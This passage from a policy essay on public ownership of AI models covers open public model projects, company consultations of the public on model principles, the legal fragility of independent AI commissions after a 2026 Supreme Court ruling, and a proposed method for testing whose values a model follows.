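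None of these models competes with the frontier. On tests of general knowledge, the larger Apertus model roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1, which was a year older, but it was weaker in mathematics and programming. Training it took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations (six per weight for each piece of text, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion pieces of text), below the 10²⁵ at which Senator Sanders's bill starts to count a model. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released two months earlier, took roughly eighty times as many operations as Apertus. Singapore's budget was about $52 million, while Anthropic's commitments for a single year exceed $70 billion.

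The three projects are good evidence that public developers can be much more open than the leading companies, but they offer little evidence about how a government would treat a powerful model of its own. Few people use the projects' models, so ministers have had little to gain by interfering with them. The developers also have not had to decide whether to withhold a model as dangerous as Mythos.

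### Asking the public directly

A developer can also bypass most of the political process and ask people directly what they want. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population in age, sex, income and region, submitted 1,127 suggestions for rules a chatbot should follow and cast 38,252 votes on one another's suggestions. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, kept the statements that different groups of voters supported, and rewrote them as principles for training.

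About half of the resulting document overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained one small model on each document. The two did equally well in mathematics and general knowledge, and people who compared them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social characteristics, such as age, disability and religion. The two models' political leanings didn't differ noticeably.

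This is the best direct evidence that public preferences can survive the last stages of the chain, because the two models differed mainly in the principles used to train them. But the method left out principles that divided the participants. If one group wanted the model to favour disadvantaged people and another wanted it to stress personal responsibility, it included neither principle. A specification has to cover such disagreements too. Anthropic also kept the right to decide what to do with the results. It used one principle from the experiment, on respect for people with disabilities, in the Claude 3 models of 2024. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff.

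In 2023, OpenAI gave $100,000 each to ten teams that were designing ways to consult the public. In August 2025, it published the results of a consultation on its Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and looked for disagreements. The two rankings mostly agreed. Where they differed, staff drafted changes, and the company adopted some and postponed or rejected others.

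Public input changed the document in OpenAI's exercise, and Anthropic's also tested how such input affected a trained model. OpenAI's had about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, an average of around 50 per country, which is too few to show what any one nation wants. Both companies could choose the questions and ignore the answers. A law could require every developer, public or private, to hold such a consultation and explain publicly why it rejected each recommendation it did not adopt.

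### Could a commission resist a president?

Many plans for public AI place an independent commission between the president and the laboratory. Senator Sanders's bill, for example, would let the president dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This wording comes from older laws, such as the 1914 act that created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection for FTC commissioners was unconstitutional. Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026) explains that the Court overturned a 1935 precedent on which many independent agencies had relied.

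President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, one of the commissioners, in March 2025. He did not accuse her of misconduct. She was told only that her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A president could therefore probably dismiss an AI commissioner for refusing to change a model's specification. Even a ruling in Slaughter's favour would have come 15 months after her dismissal, and a frontier developer may release several new models in that time.

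The Court left a narrow exception. An agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" may still fall outside the president's power of removal, according to the ruling as quoted by the National Law Review. A purely advisory panel on a model's values might qualify, but a commission that voted public shares, appointed directors and ran a state laboratory would find it hard to argue that it did. Even before the ruling, the White House had considerable influence over the trade commission's priorities, according to the law firm Weil, though protection from removal may have given commissioners from the opposing party a voice.

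Supporters of independent AI oversight often have a central bank in mind. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* compares the two rulings, in which the Federal Reserve fared better than the Federal Trade Commission. In an earlier order, the Court had called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" and linked it to the national banks of the early republic, a history that an AI commission does not share.

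Practical arrangements also help keep the Federal Reserve independent. Its governors serve 14-year terms, it normally funds itself from interest, and anyone can check inflation and employment every month. An AI commission could have long terms and perhaps its own income, but it would lack an agreed measure of whether a model reflects public values. A president who wanted to discredit its decisions could therefore more easily claim that the model was biased.

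A public broadcaster is a closer comparison, because its work is speech. In 1967 Congress set up the Corporation for Public Broadcasting as a private nonprofit and stated in law that it was not a government agency. When the White House tried to dismiss three of its five directors in April 2025, the corporation could argue in court that the president had no such power. Three months later Congress cancelled $1.1 billion of the corporation's funding at the president's request, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it. Britain's BBC has lasted longer with a ten-year charter and a fee that households pay, but ministers choose its chair and set the fee.

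An AI laboratory needs far more money than a broadcaster, so a threat to its budget would be even more effective. It could protect itself by selling its services, as the local or regional computing utilities in Schneier and Sanders's plan would. But its managers would then be under pressure to make sales again, which nationalisation was partly meant to reduce.

In the United States, the people who guard a private AI company's mission now have better legal protection against the president than members of a public commission would. He can't dismiss the OpenAI Foundation's directors or the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board, though he can still put pressure on the companies by withholding contracts or imposing export controls. But the public didn't elect these guardians and can't remove them. Congress could reduce the president's influence over a public model by writing the most important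 rules into law, requiring the laboratory to publish every change to the model's specification, and giving citizens the right to sue when the laboratory broke those rules. These measures don't depend on protecting commissioners from dismissal. Congress could apply them to private developers too, although the First Amendment would limit what it could require a private company's model to say.

### How to test whose values a model follows

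Nobody has yet compared a frontier model under public ownership with a private one, so the claim that the public one would be more faithful remains a prediction. A useful comparison would focus on questions where shareholders and the public probably want different answers, such as whether the model recommends a cheaper product from its owner's competitor, explains how to cancel a subscription, or encourages a lonely user to keep chatting. For a state-owned model, it should also include questions that affect ministers' interests, such as whether the model accurately describes a failed government programme or helps a user write a complaint about the president.

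A random sample of citizens could hear arguments from several sides and decide what good answers to a set of questions would look like before either model was trained. Independent researchers would then put the questions to both models and have people grade the answers without telling them which model gave each one. If the public model satisfied the citizens on 160 of 200 questions and the private one on 150, chance could easily account for the difference. The researchers would need more than 500 questions to be reasonably sure that a gap of five percentage points was real. They should also report the results for different groups of citizens, because a model could please a majority while treating a minority badly.

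The most revealing test would be to ask a public model the same questions before and after an election that changed the government, and to ask a new sample of citizens as well. If the model's answers changed in line with citizens' views, that would suggest it was following the public. If they moved towards the new ministers' views while citizens' views stayed the same, that would suggest it was following the government. Researchers would need to test private models on the same dates, because their developers may also change the answers to please a new president.
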